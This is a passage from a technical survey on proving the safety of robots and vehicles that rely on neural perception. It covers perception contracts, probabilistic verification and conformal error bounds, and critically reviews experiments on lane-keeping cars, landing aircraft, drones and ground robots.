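Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built an early contract of this type for a simulated electric car that keeps its lane with a camera. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in the image. Further software fits curves to them and calculates the car's sideways distance s from the lane centre and the angle ψ between the car and the lane. The controller then steers by a short formula:

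steering angle = ψ + arctan(K·s/v)

K is a constant, v is the car's speed, and the program limits the result to the car's steering range. The correctness proof has to cover this formula and the car's motion, but not LaneNet's weights.

The team divided the possible states into a grid and built the contract cell by cell. They first ran the perception software on simulated images with known true values, under varying light and on different roads. They then fitted a linear function that predicts the software's typical output from the true values, and used this prediction as the centre of M. To set the size of M, a program analysed the controller's code to find the perception outputs that would make the car violate the safety requirement, and an optimiser chose the largest set around the centre that excludes them. The calculation took a few seconds per cell. Finally, the team replaced the perception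 software with M and used CBMC, a tool that checks program code for possible violations, to confirm that the car stays safe.

This contract is correct by construction, so only conformance remained to be checked. In parts of the grid, more than 90% of the real outputs lay inside M. The match was worst in some of the safest states, such as when the car was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. In an earlier version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues attribute poor matches to the strong invariant they used as the requirement. For example, an invariant that forbids the car to move any farther from the centre allows no perception error when the car is exactly on the centre line. Astorga and colleagues point out that an invariant that only keeps the car between the lane markings tolerates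 the most error there. Low conformance can therefore result from a requirement that is stricter than safety demands, as well as from a poor network.

Astorga and colleagues use a program to find the shape of the contract. They start with images for which they know both the true state and the network's estimate. A learning algorithm proposes a logical formula, in the form of a decision tree, that covers all these pairs. A verification program then searches for a pair that satisfies the formula but would let the system leave R. If it finds one, the learning algorithm proposes a new formula that excludes that pair. They tested this on the lane-keeping car and on a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. The resulting contracts also fitted, with high precision, new images recorded while the network was steering the vehicles.

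They also argue that checking a network against its contract is a stricter test than watching for accidents. A car may finish a drive on a dry road even though its network made errors that would have taken it out of the lane at a higher speed or on a wet surface. A test that only counts lane departures would miss these errors. But the contract check needs the true state, so it can only be done in simulators and at test sites with extra sensors.

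### Searching for conditions that allow a proof

Both teams fixed the range of conditions in advance. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead presents an algorithm, DaRePC, that searches for conditions under which it can prove a contract correct. The size of M is based on data, unlike in the lane-keeping contract. For each true state x, M(x) is a ball centred on the software's typical output, with a radius large enough to cover a chosen share of the outputs, such as 91%. A reachability program then computes every state the machine could reach if perception's outputs stay within M.

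If all these states meet the requirement, the contract is correct. If at some moment none of them do, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If only some do, it splits the starting states into smaller groups and drops conditions with large perception errors. It then fits a new contract to the remaining data and tries again.

The first test used a simulated aircraft that descends towards a runway at 3 degrees and must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and heading. The simulation varied the brightness of the ambient light and the sun's angle.

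After 12 rounds, DaRePC had proved the landing safe for part of this range and excluded many combinations with very dim or very bright ambient light. It also excluded a region where the ambient light was close to normal but the sun was at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. In dimmer ambient light, sun from the same angle improved the image and the network was reliable. A tester who varied one factor at a time could easily have missed this interaction.

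The second test used a simulated drone that had to fly through a series of gates in fog and in poor light. Its software estimated the drone's position by comparing camera images with a 3D model of the room. The software was so sensitive to fog and lighting that the team required only 70% conformance. DaRePC needed 23 rounds and proved safety only for conditions close to clear and bright.

| | Landing aircraft | Drone and gates |
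|---|---|---|
| Conformance on the data used to build the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Runs that broke the requirement, proved conditions | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Runs that broke it, excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last two rows are good evidence that DaRePC separates favourable conditions from unfavourable ones. When the aircraft could start anywhere between 100 and 140 metres up, instead of between 118 and 122, the algorithm also found a real counterexample, a set of starting points and lighting conditions in which all 30 simulated landings broke the requirement.

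Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) generalise the method in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. They use their contracts to prove that the aircraft converges to its intended path and to find the conditions in which it does.

### From single images to whole runs

The theorem requires every output during a run to lie in M. In the 30 test landings, 410 of about 30,000 outputs were outside M, or about 14 per landing. Unless these outputs were concentrated in a few landings, the theorem's premise was false in most of the 30. All 30 landings still succeeded, and in 29 the aircraft stayed within the computed reachable states. The proof allows for the worst output in M at every step, so an occasional output outside M often does no harm. But the proof does not establish how many such outputs the aircraft can tolerate, or where they can occur safely.

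DaRePC estimates conformance with a standard statistical bound. If a share ĉ of n independent samples conforms, the true share c satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

c ≥ ĉ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Keeping the gap within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence requires about 34,500 samples, and the team used 40,000. Strictly, the bound holds only for a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but DaRePC fits the contract to the same samples. A fresh test set would solve this.

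The length of a run is harder to deal with. A landing has about 1,000 outputs, and the chance of even one violation stays below 1% if no more than one output in 100,000 lies outside M. Showing this at 99.9% confidence would take about 690,000 independent samples with no violations. A simulator could supply them, but successive images from one flight resemble each other and provide much less evidence than independent ones.

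Measured conformance also depends on how the samples were chosen. The same landing contract scored 92.4% on states spread across the whole range and 98.6% along actual flight paths. Even an average of 98.6% could hide a stretch near the runway where the outputs are usually wrong.

A sampled test therefore estimates the share of outputs that meet the proof's requirement under conditions like those sampled. It does not extend the proof to the real machine. The simulated landings are more direct evidence of the failure rate, and 30 successes are compatible with a rate of up to about 10%. The contract is more useful as a specification, because it gives testers a pass criterion for each image and defines which errors matter in which states.

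### Using a contract while the machine runs

A working robot doesn't know its true state, so it cannot look up M(x). It can, however, use the contract backwards. Given an output y, the inverse or preimage contains every state that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}

If a contract allows errors of up to 20% of the true distance, a report of 3 metres means the wall is between 2.5 and 3.75 metres away. As long as the software conforms to the contract, the true distance is always in this range, and the controller can plan for the worst case within it.

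Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested an inverse perception contract on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad. The contract is a small network that takes the quadcopter's own state and the pad's estimated position, and outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalises the network both for ellipsoids that miss the true position and for large ones, because an ellipsoid the size of the room would always contain the pad but be useless for landing.

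The quadcopter may switch off its motors only within a box of 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres at the pad. If the ellipsoid fits into a box of this size, the quadcopter lands at the top of the ellipsoid. Otherwise it flies to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. It landed safely in all ten trials. When it used a tiny fixed ellipsoid, and so treated every measurement as accurate, it failed in nine of ten trials.

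The experiment involved no neural perception. Standard image-processing software located a printed marker on the pad, and most of the error came from a time lag between the camera and the motion-capture system that tracked the quadcopter. The team could therefore easily change the error by delaying the images. When they increased the camera's buffer from one image to five, the share of ellipsoids that missed the true position rose from 0.19% to 11.05%. The 0.19% is less exact than it looks, because the team describes about 300 measurements per setting, and one miss in 300 would already be 0.33%. The trend is still clear, and it shows how closely an inverse contract is tied to the conditions of its training data.

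### Fifty-four driving scenarios

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses preimages to correct neural perception in simulated traffic. A car follows another vehicle at a safe distance and stays in its lane. The network YOLO v8n finds the vehicle ahead, and LaneNet finds the lane. These networks are older because a draft of the paper was already online in 2024. Together with a depth camera, they provide the distance to the vehicle, the distance to the lane centre and the car's angle to the lane.

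The team combined three tracks (a left curve, a right curve and a straight road) with six types of weather and three controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. Five types of weather had different amounts of fog and rain, and the sixth was clear. Each scenario ran with three sources of information:

| Source of information | Clear weather | Fog and rain |
|---|---|---|
| True values from the simulator | 9 of 9 safe | 45 of 45 safe |
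| YOLO and LaneNet | 9 of 9 safe | 0 of 45 safe |
| YOLO and LaneNet with correction | 9 of 9 safe | 33 of 45 safe |

The first two rows isolate the effect of perception unusually well, because the car, controller, track and weather are the same and only the source of the observations differs. Rain or a poor controller alone cannot explain the 45 failures, because the same controllers were safe in the same rain when they received the true values. In the robot-arm experiments, by contrast, many collisions remained even with exact obstacle positions.

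The 45 failures do not give a failure rate for ordinary driving, because the team deliberately chose weather in which perception breaks down. The scenarios also have limited variety, since they use only three roads and one pair of networks.

The correction has two steps. First, a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, estimates the true state from the perception output. The team trained it on about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states from 20 types of weather. Running it repeatedly with different weights gives a set of possible states, which serves as M⁻¹(y). Second, the software picks the riskiest state in the set, meaning the one closest to a collision, to leaving the lane or to facing across it. The controller then receives the values that perfect perception would report in that state.

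The theorem guarantees safety if the true state is always in the set and if any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is plausible for braking, since a car that brakes in time for a vehicle 10 metres ahead also brakes in time for one at 20. It is doubtful for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane has to steer right, and the same command could take a car near the right edge out of the lane. The same problem arose with the measurement-robust filter near the chair leg.

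In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car with the correction took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the logs recorded moments when the true state was outside the set, and Miao and colleagues attribute the failures to these violations. This explanation fits the theorem but is not fully established, because the paper does not report how often violations occurred in the 33 successful drives. Those drives probably included some, since each lasted several hundred steps and the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time on test data.

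The controllers also differed a great deal. Each faced the same 15 scenarios with fog or rain:

| Steering method | Recovered by the correction |
|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which steers towards a point farther along the road | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley, as in the lane-keeping study | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified geometric steering | 15 of 15 |

One possible reason is that some controllers steer the car to places where the networks' errors are larger or less familiar. Another is that some controllers tolerate a wrong state estimate better. Either way, a conformance figure for the perception software alone would not have predicted these results.

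The study says little about missed objects. In one of its example images, YOLO fails to detect the vehicle ahead, but the study does not explain what the correction does when there is no distance to correct.

### When the surroundings change

All these contracts describe perception under the conditions in which the data were collected. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee that weakens when new conditions differ from the old ones. It replaces the set of allowed outputs with a range of allowed probabilities.

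The method divides the states into cells and counts how often the perception software produces each estimate in each cell. If the software places the machine correctly in 180 of 200 images, the true rate is probably between about 85% and 94%. A model with such ranges instead of exact probabilities is called an interval Markov decision process. A model-checking program then finds the lowest chance of success, 1 − β, that is possible with any probabilities inside the ranges.

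Before using the machine in a new environment, engineers collect new data there and calculate how likely it is that the new error rates still lie inside the old ranges. If the software is now right in 176 of 200 images, the probability for this cell is a little under 90%. If it is right in only 140, the probability is practically zero. The result for the whole system is 1 − γ, and the complete guarantee has one probability inside another:

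P( P(success) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − γ

The inner probability is that of an outcome in a single run, such as the machine reaching its goal without a collision. The outer probability is the confidence that the model still applies. Wider ranges raise the outer probability and lower the inner one, much as a larger M makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder.

The main test used a simulated agent that had to reach a point on a plane without hitting two barriers. The agent had no camera, and the team added random noise to the estimated position of the goal. In the original environment, the model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, and the agent succeeded in every run. The confidence 1 − γ was between 65% and 78% in four separate data sets, although the environment had not changed. The team then shifted all the estimates by a constant amount in each environment. Across ten environments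 with shifts of 2.45 to 3 units, the success rate fell from 51% to 3% as the shift grew, and the confidence was always zero.

The method thus detected every environment where the guarantee had become false. The experiment doesn't show confidence declining gradually, however, because the team left out smaller shifts, where they could not establish whether the old model still applied. An intermediate confidence would be most useful in those cases.

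The reported confidence is also too optimistic for a strict guarantee. It is the median over all cells, so the model may fit much worse in up to half of them, and a single bad cell on the machine's route can cause a failure. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data would otherwise dominate the result. Even the lowest confidence for any single cell would be too high, because the theorem requires the model to fit all 576 cells at once.

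In a second test, a network used images to estimate the position of a small car that had to build up momentum to climb a hill, a standard exercise in machine learning. The model guaranteed a 99.9% chance of reaching the top within 200 steps, but this was for starting points where the car was already moving fast and only a few steps from the goal. Although both tests have just two state variables, their models contained 16,000 and 23,000 transitions. The guarantee also depends on the grid. In the first test, halving the cell width raised the guaranteed chance of success from 3.6% to 99.98% for the same agent.

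### Separate models for light and dark

Pooling data from different conditions can produce a figure that applies to none of them. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show this with TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. When they sorted headings into three classes, the network chose the right class for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues had built a single model from all the images, but Watson and colleagues built one for each lighting condition and calculated the chance that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline or turns too far away from it.

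Each model covers 20 time steps and reduces to a table that gives, for each starting state, the chance of failing and the chance of ending in each other state. Multiplying these tables gives the result for any sequence of light and dark. The figures below are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting in the central position and heading classes.

| Lighting over two periods | Chance of failure |
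|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data | 30.7% |

The pooled model overestimates the danger in good light by a factor of ten and greatly underestimates it in darkness. The same method applied to a simulated race car with a laser scanner gave a 6.9% chance of failure for four right turns in a row and 33.8% for four left turns, so designers would know where to improve the system.

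If nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance, a further rule gives a bound. Suppose that each period adds a failure chance of at most ε, and that an aircraft which has not failed ends the period with a distribution of states that again meets the starting requirement. After k periods the chance of failure is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The team proved this with ε = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark periods, which bounds the failure probability at 84% after five periods. For bright periods alone, with a stricter starting requirement, ε = 0.01 and the bound is 4.9%. The bound is valid for the model but often too high to be useful, and the team recommends treating the failure probabilities with caution because the models are highly simplified. The team also treats the observed error rates as exact, whereas Peper and colleagues use ranges.

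Both probabilistic methods assume that, given the machine's state and the general conditions, the network's errors at successive steps are independent. A shadow that misleads the network on every image along one stretch of taxiway breaks this assumption. A set-valued contract does not need it, because its proof covers any sequence of outputs inside M, including the same error repeated at every step.

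## Conformal bounds on perception error

A filter can allow for perception error only if it is given a bound ε on that error. Conformal prediction computes such a bound from a set of measured errors. The bound holds for a new case with a chosen probability, regardless of which network produced the errors or how they are distributed.

### Sorting the errors

Suppose engineers measure a network's distance error in N calibration cases that played no part in its training. They choose a failure probability α, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and use the error with rank

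k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the bound. The brackets mean rounding up. With N = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error.

With the new case added, the list has 100 errors. If the new case is exchangeable with the others, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of ranking among the lowest 95, which would keep it within the bound. If the 95th smallest of the original 99 errors is 0.3 metres, the robot at the wall can use ε = 0.3.

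The 95% is an average over cases, so the bound can hold much less often in some kinds of scene than in others. If nine scenes in ten are bright and one is dark, a bound that holds in every bright scene but only half the dark ones still holds 95% of the time overall (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%). For a robot that only works at night, that bound would fail half the time.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, but engineers usually have only one. With 99 calibration cases, about one set in 40 gives a bound that covers fewer than 90% of new cases. Engineers can guard against an unlucky set by choosing a higher rank, but this widens the bound.

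### What a whole run costs

If k is larger than N, the list has no kth error, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires at least 1/α − 1 cases, or 19 for α = 0.05.

The error bound must hold throughout a robot's run, but successive images from one run are too similar to count as exchangeable. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes a common workaround: calculate a separate bound for each time step and divide α among the steps. With α = 0.05 and a run of 100 steps, each step gets 0.05/100 = 0.0005. A finite bound then requires at least 1/0.0005 − 1 = 1,999 calibration runs. With exactly 1,999, the bound at each step is the largest error observed at that step in any calibration run.

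Engineers can avoid this problem by giving each run a single score, its largest error. If the runs are exchangeable, the 95th smallest of 99 scores bounds the error throughout a new run with 95% probability. The drawback is that a bound set by the largest errors applies at every moment. If the error is usually 0.1 metres but reaches 0.5 metres whenever the robot passes a window, the filter has to allow for 0.5 metres everywhere.

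### A conformal bound inside a filter

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, put such a bound into the measurement-robust CBF. They place a grid over the possible states and take repeated noisy measurements at each grid point j, which gives a conformal bound Eⱼ for that point. Real states lie between the points, at most a distance r from the nearest one, so the bound for all states is

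ε = max Eⱼ + (L_p·L_q + 1)·r

Here L_p limits how fast the sensor readings change with the state, and L_q limits how fast the network's output changes with the readings. Yang and colleagues used samples to estimate the slopes they needed, as in the Segway studies, so the proof again depends on estimates that could be too small.

They tested the filter on a simulated one-tenth-scale car driving along a 1.5-metre-wide corridor and around a corner. A network estimated the car's position and heading from 64 laser distance measurements with random noise. With α = 0.25, the error bound was 0.34, in a measure that combines metres and radians. The car stayed safe in 93 of 100 runs with this filter and in 16 with an ordinary CBF filter.

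The theorem does not explain the 93%. Its guarantee of 1 − α covers only the time between two control updates, and over m updates it shrinks to

(1 − α)ᵐ

With α = 0.25, the guaranteed probability is 5.6% after ten updates. The filter allowed for a total deviation of 0.35, and perception took up 0.34 of it, so the filter had to update before the car moved another 0.01. At 1 metre per second, that means 100 updates per second, or 3,000 in a 30-second run. The guaranteed probability after that many updates is practically zero. A 95% guarantee over 100 updates would require an α of about 0.0005, and therefore nearly 2,000 measurements at every grid point.

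Multiplying the probabilities also assumes independent noise at each update, which persistent errors violate, as in the probabilistic models of the taxiing aircraft.

### Different bounds in different places

Perception errors often depend on where the machine is, so Geng and colleagues divide the possible states into regions and compute a bound for each. A run's score for a region is its largest error while the machine was there. If region i's bound fails with probability at most αᵢ, the chance that any bound fails is at most the sum of the αᵢ. The method therefore splits α among a few regions instead of many time steps. If α is 5% and is split equally among seven regions, each region needs at least 139 runs through it to get a finite bound.

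A genetic algorithm chooses the borders between regions. It tries many random divisions and recombines the best ones, favoring those that give small bounds, especially in regions that the machine visits often or early, because early uncertainty grows during the run. The team chose the borders using one set of runs and calculated the bounds using another, since borders fitted to the calibration errors would make the bounds too small.

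A reachability analysis then calculates every state the machine could reach if perception error stays within each region's bound. With probability at least 1 − α, all the bounds hold and the machine therefore stays inside the calculated sets. When a set overlaps two regions, the analysis has to follow both possibilities, and the number of branches can grow quickly. The team limits this growth by grouping similar branches and replacing each group with one larger set.

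In the first test, a network trained on unblurred images used blurred images to estimate the position of the mountain car, a small car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. This mismatch does not affect the guarantee, because only the calibration runs have to match the runs in use, and both contained blur. The comparison method also gives one guarantee for a whole run, but its bounds vary with time instead of position.

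| Bounds | Width of reachable sets, summed over 90 steps | New runs within the bounds | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Time-based, best version | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

Seven regions thus gave sets about a fifth narrower than the best time-based bounds but took five times as long to verify.

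The advantage almost disappeared with a simulated racing car that used 21 laser distance readings to steer round a corner. With nine regions, the reachable sets covered 2.456 square metres, compared with 2.469 for the best time-based version, and the car provably stayed at least 21 centimetres from the walls instead of 20. Its controller always steered as far left or right as possible, so the calculation branched whenever the correct direction was uncertain. Raising the limit from 25 to 300 branches per step increased the proven distance from 9 to 21 centimetres, but also increased verification time from 49 to 213 hours.

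*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) uses error bounds that vary by region in a control barrier function (CBF) filter. In simulation, a robot had to follow a leader while keeping it within range and in the camera's view. The robot's estimates were worst when the leader was near the edge of the image, where errors also matter most. Suganda and Hu therefore set the failure probability to 0.01 near the limits, 0.10 farther inside and 0.45 in the safest region, and calibrated the bounds on 450 runs.

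| Error bound in the filter | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Bound from the safest region, used everywhere | 23 |
| Bound from the riskiest region, used everywhere | 73 |
| Different bound in each region | 95 |

The riskiest region's bound did worse than the regional bounds because it was so wide that the filter often had no valid command. The formal guarantee for the regional bounds is only 1 − (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45) = 44%, far below 95%, because the proof counts every error outside a bound as a failure, even when the leader is in the middle of the picture and the error does no harm.

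### When the filter changes the data

A conformal bound assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. But putting the bound into a filter changes how the robot moves, and therefore what its camera records. Suganda and Hu assume that the calibration runs and the new run use the same controller, which cannot be strictly true because their final controller contains bounds computed after the calibration runs.

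Geng and colleagues avoid the problem because they verify a controller without changing it. The calibration runs come from that same controller, and the bounds affect only the verification calculation. But if the analysis shows that the car could hit a wall, engineers will change the controller and then need new runs.

Yang and colleagues require the bound to hold at every grid point, so it does not matter which states the filter leads the car to. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to obstacle maps.

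### Enlarging the boxes around obstacles

Their method, PwC, takes the boxes that a detection network draws around furniture and enlarges them all by the same amount. For each of 2,000 robot positions in a calibration room, the team calculates the smallest distance q that every side of every box must move outwards for the boxes together to enclose all the furniture in view. The largest q is the room's score. As before, the bound is a high-ranking score from the sorted list of room scores.

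Each room counts as one case, so the rooms have to be exchangeable but the robot's positions do not. The planner can choose any route between the 2,000 positions without affecting the guarantee. Strictly, the calculation does not cover the pictures the robot takes while moving from one position to another.

The score also accounts for missed objects, which an error bound on a reported distance cannot do. If the detector misses a chair but finds the one next to it, q must grow until the enlarged box covers both. If it finds nothing although a chair is in view, no enlargement is enough and the room's score is infinite. The bound remains finite if the share of such rooms is within the failure rate that α allows. Objects outside the camera's view or behind other furniture do not count towards the score. The planner treats unseen space as unknown and avoids any state from which a collision would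 be inevitable.

For calibration, the team simulated 400 rooms of 8 by 8 metres, each with one to five chairs. They wanted 99% confidence, allowing for chance in which rooms were sampled, that the boxes would be right in at least 85% of new rooms. With 400 rooms, this required calibrating for roughly 89%. The boxes had to be enlarged by about 0.75 metres on each side, so a chair half a metre wide gets a box 2 metres wide.

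The robot could hardly move if these boxes stayed so large. But when the guarantee holds, it holds for all positions at once, so an obstacle must lie inside the boxes from every view. The software can therefore keep only the space where the boxes from successive views overlap, without splitting α among the views, and the blocked area shrinks as the robot moves.

The team mainly compared its method with a conformal bound that averages over rooms and positions. They ran both methods in 100 new simulated rooms, with an ordinary planner and with one that put ten times more weight on getting closer to the goal. A room counted as a misdetection if the software ever treated part of an obstacle as free space.

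| Calibration and planner | Enlargement | Rooms with a misdetection | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position, ordinary planner | 0.05 m | 54% | 14% |
| Average position, goal-focused planner | 0.05 m | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position, ordinary planner | 0.75 m | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position, goal-focused planner | 0.75 m | 2% | 0% |

Dixit and colleagues attribute the averaged bound's poor results to the planner, which leads the robot to positions that are not typical of the calibration data. This probably contributes, since misdetections rose when the planner changed. But a bound that fails in 15% of views would often fail at least once during a run even if the positions were typical, so the comparison does not separate the two causes.

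The team then tested a real four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. With PwC, the robot completed 90% of the trials safely. With the averaged bound, it misjudged free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. PwC clearly did better, but three failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 27%, so the result does not confirm the 85% guarantee. The guarantee covers only furniture that stays still, and it does not strictly apply to these rooms, which were real and mostly fuller than the simulated ones.

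### Sets of states and labels

For networks that choose from a list of classes, conformal prediction gives a set of classes that should include the right one. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use such sets for a version of the taxiing aircraft with 15 states (five positions, each with three headings). A shield is a safety filter for a system with a finite number of states and actions. Theirs allows the aircraft to go left, right or straight only if the action is safe in every state in the set. If the set includes states at both edges of the taxiway, the shield may block every action.

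They trained and calibrated the network on images from a simulated robot on a taxiway and used a model-checking program to calculate how runs of up to 30 steps would end. Compared with a shield that uses only the network's top prediction, the conformal shield generally made failures less likely. At 95% coverage, it also completed more runs. At 99% or more, the sets became so large that the aircraft was very likely to get stuck.

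No theorem yet covers this shield as a whole. The calibration images come from random positions on the taxiway, but in use the shield's choices determine where the aircraft goes. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work. They prove a bound only for perfect perception. If every allowed action has at most a probability λ of leading to failure, assuming the best possible choices afterwards, and the aircraft never gets stuck, the chance of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At their strictest setting, λ = 0.1, the bound over 30 steps is 96%, which is a weak guarantee even without perception errors.

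*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies label sets to maps. Its simulated robot has to stay 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and half a metre from trees. A segmentation network labels the camera images, and mapping software combines the labelled images into a grid that gives each cell a probability for every label. If a person stands partly behind a tree, the most likely label there may be "tree", and the robot would then pass too close to the person.

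The team gives each calibration environment a score of 1 − p, where p is the lowest probability that the map assigned to a correct label in any cell, at any time and on any path. In a new environment, each cell's set contains every label with a probability of at least 1 minus the conformal bound. The planner keeps the largest distance that any label in the set requires. If no path remains, the robot explores until the sets shrink. The team calibrated the method on 50 environments and tested it on 61 new ones.

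| Labels the planner uses | All sets contained the right label | Missions completed safely | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets, 95% target | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal sets, 90% target | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Sets based on the map's own probabilities, 90% target | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely label only | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

The third row shows why calibration is necessary. Sets built from the map's own probabilities were supposed to be right 90% of the time, but they were right throughout a run in fewer than half the environments. Conformal sets made the robot more cautious, so it travelled about 50% farther than the one that used only the most likely label.

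This method covers some segmentation misses. If the network labels a person as a tree or background, the conformal set can still include "person", as long as the depth camera returned a reading from that cell. The guarantee explicitly excludes objects from which the sensor gets no reading, which could include a glass door, because the map treats those cells as free. The guarantee also requires the worst case over all possible paths, but the team used ten paths per environment.

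### Limiting how much the network misses

A related technique limits the average share of object pixels that a segmentation network misses. Lowering the threshold at which the network marks a pixel can only reduce the misses, so engineers look for the highest acceptable threshold. If Lᵢ is the share of object pixels missed in calibration image i, they choose the highest threshold for which

(L₁ + … + L_N + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α

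The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result in the new image. If the new image is exchangeable with the others, the expected share of its pixels that are missed is at most α. With 99 images and α = 0.05, the shares missed in each image may add up to at most 4, an average of 4.04% per image. Statisticians call this method conformal risk control.

An average of 5% missed pixels can mean that the network misses 5% of every object, or that it marks everything perfectly in 19 out of 20 images and nothing in the other one. The share of objects missed is more useful for a filter, and the same formula works with that share as L.

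Misses that persist are the most dangerous, and a limit per image does not control how long they last. Engineers could instead score each calibration drive by its longest gap in detecting a nearby object. If the 95th smallest score in 99 drives is 0.8 seconds, the longest gap in a new drive will be at most 0.8 seconds with 95% probability. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second would then allow an extra 1.6 metres for late detection. This works only if the calibration drives cover the objects and conditions that the robot will meet.

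Lower thresholds also produce more false alarms, which is a serious cost when the objects are as rare as those in the road-anomaly benchmarks.

### When conditions change

None of these guarantees holds if the new cases come from different conditions than the calibration data. Suppose a fifth of new scenes are foggy, the calibration data include no fog, and the bound always fails in fog. If the bound holds in 95% of the other scenes, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% = 76%.

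Sundarsingh and colleagues measured this effect. They kept the 90% calibration but changed the number and placement of the trees and moved the time of day from midday to dawn and dusk. The share of environments in which all sets contained the right label fell from 90% to 80%. The share of missions that were safe fell less, from 97% to 93%, because a wrong set does not always lead the robot too close to something.

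If engineers know how much more common each condition has become, they can give the matching calibration cases more weight. This helps when fog is more frequent than before, but not when the calibration data contain no fog.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the bound during use instead. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, explain the standard rule. The software replaces the fixed α with a value αₖ that changes at every step:

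αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ)

Here eₖ is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound (a failure) and 0 otherwise (a success), and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each failure lowers αₖ by 0.0095, which widens the next bound, and each success raises αₖ by 0.0005. One failure balances 19 successes, so the long-run failure rate settles at 5%, even if conditions change unpredictably.

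This guarantee covers only the average failure rate, so failures can still cluster. For example, after 1,000 successes in clear weather, αₖ has risen from 0.05 to 0.55 and the bound has become very narrow. If the car then enters fog, the bound can fail 58 times in a row before αₖ reaches zero and the bound becomes infinite. All the failures occur in the fog, but the failure rate over all 1,058 steps is 5.5%, close to the target.

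The rule also reacts the same way to an error one centimetre outside the bound as to one that causes a crash. Wu and colleagues call this "severity-blindness" and multiply the response to a failure by 1 + β·c, where c measures the severity of any safety violation and β is a constant. If β is 4 and c is 0.5, the failure counts three times as much, and αₖ falls by 0.0295 instead of 0.0095. The bound then widens faster, but only after the violation.

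A more basic obstacle to using such rules for perception is that the software must learn the true value soon after each estimate to calculate eₖ. Wu and colleagues study machines with unknown dynamics, where the next measured state shows how wrong the last prediction was. The latent filter by Cao and Bansal, which widens its range of states after wrong predictions, has the same advantage. However, a robot that misjudges its distance from a wall may have no better measurement to compare with its estimate, and one that fails to detect a glass door records no error until it collides with the door.

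### Rare failures

A failure probability of 5% or 15% per run is far too high for a car. To limit it to one in a million, the formula requires at least 999,999 calibration runs with known true values. With exactly that number, the bound is the largest score, so a single run in which the network misses an object makes the bound infinite. Engineers can simulate a million runs, but then the simulated images have to be exchangeable with real ones.

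With a larger α, rare failures have little or no effect on the bound. Suppose one room in 1,000 has a glass partition that the detector never finds. A calibration set of 400 rooms contains no such room 67% of the time. Even if it contains one, the 85% bound hardly changes, because the method can disregard the worst tenth of the rooms. The guarantee remains correct even though the robot runs into every glass partition in its path.

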